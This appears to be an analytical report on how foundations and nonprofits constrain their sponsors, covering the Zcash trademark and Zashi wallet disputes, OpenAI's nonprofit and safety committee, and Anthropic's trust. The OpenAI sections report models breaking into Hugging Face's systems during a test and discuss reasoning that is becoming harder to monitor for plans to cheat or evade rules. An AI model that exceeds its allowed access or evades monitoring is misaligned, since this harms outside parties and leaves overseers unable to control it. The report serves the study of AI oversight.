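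A former Ethereum Foundation employee replied that the trademark agreement did not control what people built, and that such trademarks mainly stop scams. He recalled at least 50 cases in which the Ethereum Foundation's lawyers acted against misuse of its name. Swihart was right that the contract required both organizations to approve any upgrade that used the Zcash name, but he could not show an upgrade that would have happened without that requirement.

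A dispute in 2024 came closer. ECC drafted a plan to extend the development fund for a year on the condition that the organizations establish a new funding model that did not send coins directly to them. In the Zcash Foundation's *ZF Board Statement Regarding ECC's Proposed Mandate for a Non-Direct Funding Model*, the directors refused to commit to a model whose details nobody had worked out. ECC withdrew its draft and backed somebody else's plan, which required the organizations only to research the idea. A foundation representative, not speaking for its board, then wrote that the foundation had no problem with that wording.

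ECC did change its plan, but the foundation did not constrain it in the sense used here. The foundation argued its case and made a recommendation, and it did not mention the trademark in its statement. ECC may have had the veto in mind when it withdrew the draft, but it may also have preferred the other plan because more people supported it.

### ECC gives up its half

Swihart returned to ECC as chief executive in December 2023, and the company soon announced that it wanted to end the agreement. According to Electric Coin Co.'s *Ending the Zcash trademark agreement will increase decentralization and resilience*, the contract had left the governance of Zcash in the hands of two organizations, or on a "darker view" two people and their boards. ECC also thought that this was legally dangerous. The SEC had subpoenaed both organizations in 2023, and a currency that two American nonprofits appeared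 to control might attract more attention. (The SEC closed its investigation of the foundation in January 2026 without taking action.)

ECC's account of the contract's origin is hard to reconcile with what happened in 2019. ECC said it first intended to give the trademark away without restrictions, and proposed the shared veto only after "some contention", to stop the foundation from deciding alone. But in August 2019, the contention was about ECC's wish to keep deciding alone.

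ECC knew that leaving the trademark agreement would give the foundation sole ownership of the name and full power over it. It asked the foundation to use the trademark only against scammers, not to steer the network, and to consider giving the trademark up. It also asked for a license to keep running the z.cash website. ECC had nothing to bargain with except its veto, which it was about to surrender. In the discussion under Electric Coin Co.'s *Announcing ECC/Bootstrap's intent to terminate the Zcash trademark agreement*, the foundation replied that it looked forward to talks and that the two boards had agreed to joint meetings but had not yet held them.

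ECC ended the agreement in August 2024, according to Barbosa, a reporter at Coinspeaker. The foundation kept the trademark and continued to enforce it. In December 2025, after six community members complained, it asked a tiny venture called Zcash Strategy to hand over its web address. Some users thought the venture looked like a scam, while others thought the foundation was bullying a supporter.

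By then the foundation held the name without the limits ECC had negotiated, so the 2019 result had outlasted the contract. But ECC left voluntarily, and nothing suggests the foundation pushed it out.

### A charity that owned the company

ECC had been a for-profit company with ordinary shareholders. In 2020 they gave their shares to Bootstrap, a new public charity, which could appoint ECC's leaders and had to approve any sale of ECC's main assets. On paper, Bootstrap had a far stronger position than the foundation because it did not need to threaten the company from outside.

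Bootstrap's share of the mining rewards ended in November 2024. According to Electric Coin Co.'s *ECC Transparency Report for Q4 2024*, that share had not covered ECC's costs in the final months. ECC therefore needed another source of income. It had released a wallet app, Zashi, in 2024, which later earned fees when people used it to exchange Zcash for other currencies.

In October 2025 the price of Zcash rose from $70 to $150 in less than a week, and outside investors became interested. According to *What Happened*, the Bootstrap board's account of the dispute, the deal that followed would move the Zashi wallet and some other assets to a new for-profit company, which would hire the team that had built the wallet. Swihart, the chief executive of Bootstrap, the seller, would be the new company's founder and chief executive. That December he also became a strategic adviser to Cypherpunk Technologies,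 a listed company that buys and holds Zcash and later invested in the new company.

The board gives inconsistent dates for the talks. It places the investment opportunity in late October, but it also complains of 60 days without documents, counted from October 4. It later told critics that two directors had gone with Swihart to a first meeting with the deal's outside promoter on October 4, which partly explains the difference. But if investors made their proposal only in late October, the board waited about five weeks for the documents. The first documents came on December 3, and a different deal structure followed about ten days later. On December 20, Bootstrap's directors learned that they had until January 1 to approve the deal.

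### What the offer was worth

The price was $1.5 million, payable over nine years. The board compared this with its own figures for the assets people had donated to Bootstrap, $47 million, and for what Zashi was earning at its late-2025 rate, $4 million to $5 million a year. The table below is calculated from these figures, and its last row assumes yearly payments and a 10 percent interest rate.

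| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Payment each year | $166,667 |
| One payment, as a share of a year's wallet revenue | 3.3% to 4.2% |
| One payment, in days of wallet revenue | 12 to 15 |
| Whole price, in months of wallet revenue | 3.6 to 4.5 |
| Whole price, as a share of the donated assets | 3.2% |
| Whole price, if paid at once instead of over nine years | About $960,000 |

The $47 million comparison is the weaker of the two because it covers everything Bootstrap had received, while the buyer would have gotten the wallet and what the board called "a handful of valuable digital assets". Bootstrap would presumably have kept its own coins, which the board valued at roughly $25 million.

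The revenue comparison is stronger evidence, but it also has problems. The board took one quarter's fees during a trading frenzy and assumed they would continue all year. Zcash's price had already fallen 55 percent from its peak by early December, and trading fees usually fall when excitement does. The wallet's revenue also may not have covered the cost of the team that ran it, since Bootstrap had only enough cash and similar assets for seven and a half months of costs.

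Even so, the price looks low. Even if revenue had halved, the buyer would have come out ahead each year as long as it kept more than about 8 percent of that revenue as profit, and it would have owed nothing after nine years. The best argument for a low price is that Zashi's code was open source, so anyone could copy it for free. The buyer was paying for the name, the existing users and a clear legal title, which would be worth much less to Bootstrap once the team left.

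Appraisers commonly value an asset in three ways. They can look at what similar assets sold for, what it would cost to build again, or how much money it will earn. The deal's backers asked the board to sign a resolution stating that it had a valuation of each kind. In Bootstrap's *Responding to Concerns*, the directors rejected all three:

- The "market" valuation was really an estimate of what it would cost to rebuild the wallet. Swihart alone had managed the firm that produced it, and it left out some of the assets that the buyer would get.
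- The "cost" valuation was supposed to come from an internal audit, but nobody gave the board any documents from one.
- The "income" valuation was the buyer's own offer. An offer can indicate value if the buyer is a stranger and other bidders have had a chance, but here the buyer included insiders and nobody had looked for a rival bid.

These objections are persuasive, particularly the last. An estimate of programmers' wages does not measure what a wallet's users are worth, and an insider's offer shows only what the insider would like to pay. The staff answered that a law firm, Bryan Cave, had called the deal "legally permissible and not uncommon" in November. The board replied that the phrase came at the start of a memo and depended on steps set out in the next fifteen or so pages, and that the deal's backers had not followed those steps.

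The directors said the law required them to refuse. In their first public statement, Bootstrap's *We Are All Zashi*, they said the board had "no discretion on these matters" and warned that any donor could sue and that a court might undo the transfer. They probably overstated the risk of donor lawsuits, because American courts usually leave such cases to state attorneys general. They also cited lessons from OpenAI's restructuring, which had drawn scrutiny over conflicts of interest and the value of charitable assets.

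The law did, however, allow a sale if the price was fair and people without a stake in the deal made the decision. The directors had set up a special committee that excluded the insiders, but they judged that the deal did not offer a fair price. Charity law gave them a strong reason to refuse, but Bootstrap still had to use its own power not to sign.

### The walkout

The staff had real grievances. In letters that Bootstrap's board quotes in its replies, employees complained that the directors had been absent for years while an underfunded, understaffed team kept Zcash going, and became interested only when money appeared. One suggested that the board was trying to extract value the workers had created. The board answered that it had spent much of 2024 and 2025 looking for ways to raise money. Most of the staff's letters are public only in the extracts the board chose to answer, so the staff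 may have made better arguments than these.

In late December the staff sent a formal notice claiming the protection US labor law gives to workers who act together. The board said managers do not have this protection, and the workers were trying to force a sale to a company they would partly own. It summarized their ultimatum as a choice between accepting $1.5 million and getting nothing, because everyone would walk out if the board refused.

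On January 2, 2026, the board put Swihart on paid leave. It said, not very convincingly, that this would give him time to start his new company, and added that he had refused to meet the directors except on his own conditions. It also removed Paul Brigner, an ECC vice president, from Bootstrap's board, though he kept his ECC job. According to the staff, within 45 minutes of the suspension the board told ECC's finance director to sell about 8,000 Zcash coins, worth about $4 million. The finance director did not sell them. The staff called the order retaliation and possibly insider trading, while the board called it ordinary caution with money it might need for salaries.

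Swihart left on January 4, and most of the others followed on January 6. In a public statement quoted in The Block's *Zcash developers quit, form new company after board clash* (2026), he said the whole team had been "constructively discharged", a legal term for when an employer makes a job so bad that resigning counts as being fired. Staff called the suspension and Brigner's removal retaliation, and said both showed that no contract was safe. The board replied that the employees' pay and duties had not changed, and that courts reserve the term for much worse treatment. No court ruled on either argument.

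Both sides also claimed to be in charge. Swihart and Brigner said that the directors' three-year terms had expired, which would have let Brigner appoint a new board. The directors answered that under Delaware law they kept their seats until someone replaced them. If Brigner had been right, the sponsor's side could have approved its own deal.

The departing staff did not hand over access to company accounts, according to Bootstrap. Within days they had a web page for a replacement wallet, codenamed CashZ. Community groups tried to calm users by saying the same people would continue the same work at a new company. One such notice, *Clarification for Zcash users about news of ECC team "leaving"* (2026), attributed a price drop of about 20 percent in a few hours to alarming headlines. The Zcash network kept running.

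The walkout shows how little control a charity can get from owning a company when all the company's value lies in people who are free to leave. Bootstrap owned all of ECC but could not keep its employees for a week. They could move more easily than most because the code was open, users cared more about the currency than about who employed its developers, and investors were already waiting. The Breitmans had only threatened something similar at Tezos.

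Zaki Manian, a director who became interim chief executive, seems to have accepted that the refusal might destroy the asset it was meant to protect. He reportedly told an employee that if the process left the wallet worthless, "we have fulfilled our obligations". The board said he meant that a charity's directors are legally judged on whether their process was fair. Such a legal duty can make directors refuse a sponsor even when weighing the gains and losses would favor giving in.

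### The settlement

The team could have continued with CashZ and left Bootstrap with an abandoned wallet, but it sought to acquire Zashi instead. On or shortly after February 12, 2026, Fairless, Garman and colleagues announced in *A message from the Bootstrap board* that the charity had authorized the transfer of the wallet and its intellectual property. ECC would close and its web address would go to the buyer, while the four directors kept their seats.

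Bootstrap also gave up its role as a keyholder for the "lockbox", a pool of coins that the network sets aside for development. The z.cash website and the main Zcash account on X went to the Zcash Foundation, which promised to help spread out their ownership. ECC had wanted to decentralize those assets for years, so the transfer was hardly a concession by the staff.

Neither side has published the price. In the discussion under Bootstrap's announcement, someone involved in the dispute wrote that the Zashi property "has been sold", which suggests that the charity received something. Another participant asked twice whether Bootstrap would keep any assets, apparently without getting an answer.

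The new company, Zcash Open Development Lab (ZODL), had the backing of a16z, Paradigm, Coinbase and others as of March 9, according to Cypherpunk Technologies' *Cypherpunk Makes $5M Investment into Zcash Open Development Lab (ZODL)* (2026). Miles Jennings, who had argued against crypto foundations, works for a16z's crypto arm. The round raised about $25 million. Cypherpunk's $5 million alone was more than three times what the insiders had offered Bootstrap for the Zashi wallet, although investors were also paying for the team's future work.

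ZODL announced its funding only after the dispute was over, which suggests that the staff settled to reassure investors, who would be wary of a company whose main product might belong to a charity. Bootstrap could not make the developers stay, but it could withhold clear legal title to the product, and that probably mattered to those investors.

Bootstrap, the charity, *blocked* the December offer. It only *delayed* the larger plan, by about six weeks, because the wallet and the developers still ended up in a for-profit company led by Swihart, as he had wanted. The outcome would count as *reshaped* if the final price was much higher than the December offer. Bootstrap's bargaining position had strengthened because investors wanted certainty, but it had also weakened because an app without developers loses value quickly.

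The board's own standard for an acceptable deal required either that the new owner keep safeguards equivalent to those of a nonprofit or that Bootstrap get enough money to support other parts of Zcash. The published terms include no such safeguards, so whether the deal met the standard depends on the price, which only the parties know.

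## OpenAI: a nonprofit with power over model releases

The nonprofit that controls OpenAI faced a staff revolt in 2023 after its directors dismissed the chief executive. Bootstrap later faced a similar revolt at Zcash. Since 2023, two state attorneys general have secured new terms for OpenAI's nonprofit, including the power to halt the release of an AI model. The chair of the nonprofit's safety committee has testified that the committee formally asked for delays twice.

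### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned within five days. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes an employee revolt and huge pressure from investors, after which most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and director who took part in the dismissal, later testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Mira Murati, a former chief technology officer, said that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth. Piedmont Exedra reported that Natasha McCauley, a director since 2018, resigned after Altman was reinstated.

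An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal. If that is right, the board was trying to change who ran the company, not to stop a product or a deal, and the change lasted only a few days.

The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it could not replace a rebellious workforce or nervous investors in less than a week. Unlike Zcash's staff, OpenAI's employees did not have to leave, because their revolt was enough to bring him back. Directors who joined later knew what had happened to those who used the nonprofit's strongest power, which probably makes a second dismissal less likely.

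### How the nonprofit kept its control

The Safety and Security Committee was much weaker at first. Morris (2024) reported in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* that Altman would lead it, weeks after he had dismantled OpenAI's AI safety team. Its job was to make recommendations, and it was unlikely to refuse the chief executive who led it. In September 2024 the nonprofit's board gave the committee authority to oversee safety practices across OpenAI, in a written resolution that OpenAI has not published. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became the committee's chair.

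That December OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have made this authority almost meaningless. A new company would run the business, and the nonprofit would do charitable work in areas such as health care and education. According to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had objected to the plan, the nonprofit would have had no more say than any other minority shareholder.

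Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, opened a review in October 2024. Under Delaware law, she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. In 2025, after she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed the issue, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits the change to the two attorneys general. Jennings's office has an interest in claiming credit, but the order of events supports the claim.

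The attorneys general therefore *reshaped* the company's plan. The nonprofit's directors controlled OpenAI at the time and had the legal power to reject the plan, but there is no public sign that they tried. The foundation's constraint on the company in this episode counts as *no effect*. If the decision had been left to its board, the nonprofit would probably have lost its power to refuse the company anything.

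Altman has defended the move toward a for-profit structure as the only way to raise the money OpenAI needed. At the trial of a lawsuit brought by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk, Altman denied trying to "steal a charity", according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI signed its agreement with California on October 27, 2025, and Delaware announced matching commitments the next day. The commercial business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. Its purpose is the same as the nonprofit's mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most human work) benefits all of humanity.

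The table lists the main terms, most of them from the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), along with limits that critics have identified or that are evident in the text itself.

| Subject | What the nonprofit gained or kept | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The company's directors | The nonprofit alone appoints them, and it can remove them. | Other shareholders can also remove up to a third of them in any twelve months, by a two-thirds vote. |
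| Safety and security decisions | Directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. | OpenAI has not published how it defines these decisions. |
| Model releases | The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. | The resolution and the contract that spell out its powers are not public. |
| Separate directors | The committee's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board. One more such director had to follow within a year. | All the others may sit on both boards. |
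| Staff and technology | The company must provide what the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. | The nonprofit has to ask. |
| State oversight | The attorney general gets 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control or weaker rights. | The term requires notice, not the state's consent. |

Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance profit against its mission, but the rule on safety decisions forbids this. If a release looked dangerous, OpenAI's directors could not consider the billions it would earn. But the rule covers only safety and security. Not For Private Gain criticizes it for leaving out lobbying, where commercial interests could also conflict with the mission.

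The memorandum gives the state a way to enforce these terms, since disputes go to a San Francisco court. In the earlier software disputes, no government was a party to the agreement between the foundation and its sponsor. The CNCF had to rely on a written promise that Synadia's lawyers called too vague.

Critics have also objected to OpenAI's removal of the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing, which Fortune (2026) reported. However, the memorandum relies on the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so a new summary on a tax form does not change what directors must consider. The edit may reflect what OpenAI wanted to emphasize, but it is weak evidence that the nonprofit gave anything up.

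### Two formal requests for a delay

The best evidence that the committee uses its power comes from Musk's lawsuit against Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Microsoft. Kolter testified that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models" (trial transcript, May 12, 2026, quoted in Not For Private Gain, 2026). He added that it had also caused delays on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before a final review. He said that the company had not pushed back.

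This episode comes closest of any at OpenAI to meeting the test for a constraint. The company was preparing to release particular models, the committee used a power it held, and the company waited. The grade is *delayed* because nothing in the testimony suggests that the company gave up a model or released a substantially different one.

It is hard to tell how much the delays mattered, because in the quoted passages Kolter did not name the models or say how long their releases were delayed or what worried the committee. His description would fit a two-day wait for a missing test result or a two-month wait for new safeguards. It is also unclear whether the requests came before or after the 2025 agreement. Kolter probably did not invent the delays, since he was testifying under oath, but he chairs the committee and had reason to show that it works.

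The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI's executives respect the committee, or that the committee has asked only for minor concessions. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because a company racing its rivals should object to an expensive delay at least once. People behaved very differently during the 2023 dismissal, when the board asked for something they were unwilling to give.

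Lévesque's *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026) compares the legal structures of leading AI companies and concludes that all of them resolve conflicts between mission and money in favor of money. Kolter's testimony is the best counterexample from OpenAI, but it is only a small one until the cost of the delays is known.

According to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), Musk's side argued that the nonprofit still existed but that OpenAI had sidelined it. His two claims concerned whether the defendants had wrongly profited from a charity and did not require the court to decide how far the committee's power over releases extends. The trial's testimony is therefore more useful here than any finding of liability.

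### Nine directors with two sets of duties

Two OpenAI Foundation directors, Kolter and Paul Christiano (who joined in September 2026), do not sit on the company's board. The other nine, including any on the safety committee, have duties to the company's shareholders as well as to the nonprofit. The memorandum requires directors who sit on both boards to attend yearly training on these duties, given by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

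The nonprofit's right to choose the company's directors means little if the same people make up both boards, because they would have to dismiss themselves. Ellen Aprill, a law professor who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

The coalition Not For Private Gain estimates that the nonprofit's stake in OpenAI was worth about $190 billion after the company raised money in March 2026. If a postponed release lowered the company's value by 1 percent, the nonprofit would lose about $1.9 billion on paper, nearly twice the $1 billion minimum it planned to spend over the next year. The nonprofit also holds a warrant, a right to additional shares, which takes effect if the value of the company's shares rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The coalition worries that this rewards speed.

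The rule on safety decisions forbids directors from considering these sums. But the nonprofit funds causes such as curing diseases, so a director could easily come to see a higher share price as good for the mission. The rule excludes that reasoning because the nonprofit is itself a shareholder, but nobody outside the boardroom could tell whether a director had followed the rule.

Not For Private Gain counts six of the ten directors serving just before Christiano joined as having commercial links to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run the banks Nubank and BNY, which are both OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that about two months after the 2025 agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman,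 Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo own shares.

These ties create different incentives. A bank that relies on OpenAI's models has good reason to want them secure, and Vince might be a stricter judge of some risks than an academic would be. Stakes in OpenAI's suppliers are more troubling, because their value depends on OpenAI continuing to buy more. The memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but it lets the company's board decide who qualifies.

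### What the committee can find out for itself

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for judging whether a model is safe to release, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether to release the model, and the committee can intervene. The committee therefore probably works from material that the company's staff prepared for the chief executive. Kolter's mention of a "final review" suggests that the committee routinely sees models before release, which is better than reviewing them only after a complaint.

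The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, to run grants and general operations, and still had no chief executive in September. If the committee lacks staff, the agreement is not the obstacle, because the nonprofit's board has the last word on which employees and resources the company must provide. The board could ask for a team of evaluators at any time. Like the CNCF with the NATS trademark, the board may be leaving a right unused until it urgently needs it.

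Taylor's testimony strengthened this suspicion. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The critics think this shows he does not see oversight as the nonprofit's job. However, the question was about research, so he may have been explaining who employs the researchers. The OpenAI Foundation itself describes the committee as governing safety and security across all of OpenAI.

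In August 2026 OpenAI broke up its Preparedness team, which had assessed the most extreme risks, and gave its work to other groups. Brockman said that this would create "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* offers an argument in his favor, that a central team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them. But the change also removes one group inside the company that could judge a model without having helped to build it. That loss would matter more to the committee than to a regulator with its own experts.

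The written rules do not fully reflect the committee's powers either. When Not For Private Gain completed its audit in September 2026, OpenAI had not updated the Preparedness Framework since April 2025. The framework did not mention the new company or the committee's power to halt a release. It also lacked safeguards for models at the highest risk level, which OpenAI had promised to add before any model reached that level. By the time of the audit, OpenAI had judged that Astra, its next major model, might be at that level for hacking. OpenAI said in August that it would rewrite the framework, and it has since released Astra models.

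In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California and European law. It covers models that OpenAI has released to outsiders and, in some cases, models used internally that might evade human oversight. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the older Preparedness Framework. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each failure to follow the framework that the law requires. So if OpenAI promised more in the Preparedness Framework, the committee may be the only body that can hold the company to those additional promises.

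### The summer 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that it had missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI (2026) said that the committee and outside advisers were overseeing its review of the incident. The company tightened its controls "at the cost of research velocity" and regularly briefed the committee on the effects. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI also paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Not For Private Gain reports that this run restarted on August 28.

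A strong committee might demand costly pauses like these, but OpenAI presents them as its own decisions, and no public document shows that the committee ordered them. OpenAI had just broken into somebody else's systems, so it had plenty of other reasons to slow down, including customers, regulators and the police. The committee therefore had no known effect on these events, though it may have pressed for the pauses in private.

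The committee's best-known power, halting model releases, would not have prevented the incident because the most capable model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. The committee also has authority over safety practices in development, which should include internal tests. The most important unanswered question about its performance is whether anyone told it about the earlier warnings. The answer would show whether the company left its overseer uninformed or the committee knew about the warnings and let testing continue despite its power to intervene.

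Not For Private Gain marks OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that directors consider only the mission in safety decisions. The incident is poor evidence for that charge, because staff can overlook warnings even when directors aren't considering profit. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that models had entered outside systems during tests that summer, so OpenAI's structure probably did not cause the lapse, though it also did not stop it. California's attorney general, who negotiated the 2025 terms, is investigating.

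### A critic joins the committee

On September 9, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano would join its board and the safety committee, and would attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on making AI systems do what people intend, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit in the same field. He also advises the US government's center for AI standards, where he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI.

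Christiano's views are pessimistic for a director of an AI developer. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the chance that people catastrophically and irreversibly lose control of AI at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years, though he stressed that these figures were rough and subjective. He wrote that neither the industry nor OpenAI was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that developers should slow down if necessary. He said his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and asked outsiders to judge the company by behavior they can verify.

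*OpenAI Report Card* gives the nonprofit little credit for appointing Christiano, which it says looked like public relations after the summer's incident. The 2025 agreement required a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board, and the appointment met that requirement about six weeks before the deadline. The state, not the nonprofit, did create the seat. But the nonprofit could have filled it with somebody much less likely to object in public, and Taylor said that Christiano would strengthen the committee's work.

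Christiano has no vote at the company, and he and Kolter hold two of the eleven seats on the nonprofit's board. If the committee ever blocked an important model, the other nine directors could presumably replace its members. They would have to notify California's attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority. So far, the appointment has had no effect on the company's conduct that outsiders can see. It does give the committee a member who could resign and tell the public what had happened, which a company preparing to sell shares would want to avoid.

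### The dismissed researchers' appeal

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who then wrote to the committee and two other internal bodies. They objected that the company had dismissed them abruptly and very publicly, and that rumors were circulating about why, including an allegation, which nobody had raised with them, about a board-level memo.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni denied leaking a story to the press. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator, during the investigation of the summer's incident. He said he had followed company policies, which were still changing. Balesni had been working on an agreement between AI companies and said board members and senior executives knew about it. Wang said she had opened a sensitive email by accident, because the company had failed to remove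 her access to an executive's inbox, and had reported it within minutes.

The letter gives only the researchers' side, so it cannot settle whether OpenAI had good reason to dismiss them. It matters here because of what it asked the committee to protect. Part-time directors depend on employees who are willing to report problems, and the researchers warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. They made three requests:

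- OpenAI should keep its promise to give outside safety evaluators a continuing place inside the company.
- It should not develop models whose behavior is harder to monitor.
- It should state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations.

OpenAI acted on the first request. On November 16, it began a trial in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce evaluate its models and safeguards from within the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The rules cover disputes, conflicts of interest and what the evaluators may publish. METR's inclusion is evidence against the fear that the dismissals would end its work with OpenAI. But Altman had promised the trial on September 12, before the dismissals, and there is no evidence that the committee had to insist on it. The committee's rating for this episode is therefore also *no effect*.

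The request about monitoring would be a much better test. Developers often read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which can reveal plans to cheat or evade a rule. The researchers wrote that this was becoming less reliable in Astra-class models, and quoted OpenAI's chief scientist calling the trend negative. Not For Private Gain cites a press report that Astra used a technique that made it smarter and cheaper but harder to monitor. If the report is accurate, OpenAI had a commercial reason to accept weaker safety monitoring, and the committee exists to decide that kind of conflict. The committee could have required OpenAI to restore monitoring before release, but there is no public record that it did.

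### The first report on the mission

The memorandum requires the company to publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. The restructuring was completed in late October 2025, so the first report was due around the end of October 2026. None had been published when Not For Private Gain finished its audit in September 2026.

A report could clear up much of what the audit leaves open. Of the 20 commitments it checks, the audit rates five as met and eight as "presumed" met, which usually means that nobody has seen evidence either way. It rates three as potentially broken, one as partly met, and three as uncertain or not yet due. The audit was written by people who had opposed much of the restructuring, yet it did not find one commitment that OpenAI had clearly broken. It also could not confirm most of the commitments that matter for the committee, such as whether the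 contract giving the committee an approval right is still in force.

They asked OpenAI to explain when the committee had delayed models, whether it had reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon, and what staff it had. They also asked about a promise in the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that the agreement requires the company to publish. OpenAI promised that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. Keeping that promise would constrain OpenAI far more than any delay Kolter described. But Not For Private Gain points out that the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would be legally binding.

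OpenAI may sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. The memorandum protects the nonprofit's power to appoint directors for as long as it keeps its special shares, but lets the nonprofit's board, which overlaps with the company's, decide whether to give them up. Once the shares trade publicly, a long delay to an important model could also lower the share price the same day, making it easier for investors to see what the committee's refusals cost them.

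## Anthropic's trust and the Agentic AI Foundation: what each can and cannot refuse

OpenAI's nonprofit has a written power over model releases, but most of its directors also owe duties to the company's shareholders. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has almost the reverse arrangement. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of trustees who own no part of the company and choose most of its directors, but have no authority over its day-to-day decisions. Anthropic created the trust, so the company counts as the sponsor here and the trust as the foundation, even though the trust holds no software.

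### One share and four seats

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its prospectus, the legal document that describes a company to buyers, explains who votes on what. The table combines the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with details from Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

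| Class | Who holds it | Share of profits? | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | Yes | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote in total |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote |
| T | The trust | No | A majority of the directors, and nothing else |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |
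| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |

The founders' single share decides almost every general vote, including the election of three of the seven directors. If most founders cannot agree on how to use it, its votes follow those of the Class A holders. The share lapses once their joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, and the founders cannot use their 50.1 percent to choose the trust's directors.

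The trust elects the other four directors and can remove them. It gained this power in stages. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), it has had the right to fill all four seats since February 2026.

But the trust has not always filled its board seats. Jay Kreps left one in May, and the trust had not replaced him by October 7, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The trust therefore went without its majority for more than four months. The CNCF made a similar mistake when it left the NATS trademark with Synadia. Zinner also notes that one of the trust's four seats carries an additional approval requirement, so the trust may count on only three in a serious dispute.

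### Who the trustees are

The trust has places for five trustees, and one was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. The trustees appoint new members by majority vote and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. They must give advance notice of appointments to the board's nominating and governance committee. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors on that committee, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used an exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on it. The notice gives the company a chance to object before an appointment becomes public, but not a veto.

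Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, so a company that dislikes a trustee cannot simply send a replacement, as a Platinum member of the Linux Foundation can.

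Anthropic (2026) states that trustees hold no equity in the company. This is the trust's main advantage over the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth depends on OpenAI's value. Anthropic has put about 5 percent of its stock, worth about $75 billion at the November 20 closing price, into a new Public Benefit Fund for donations. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, describes the fund as separate from the trust.

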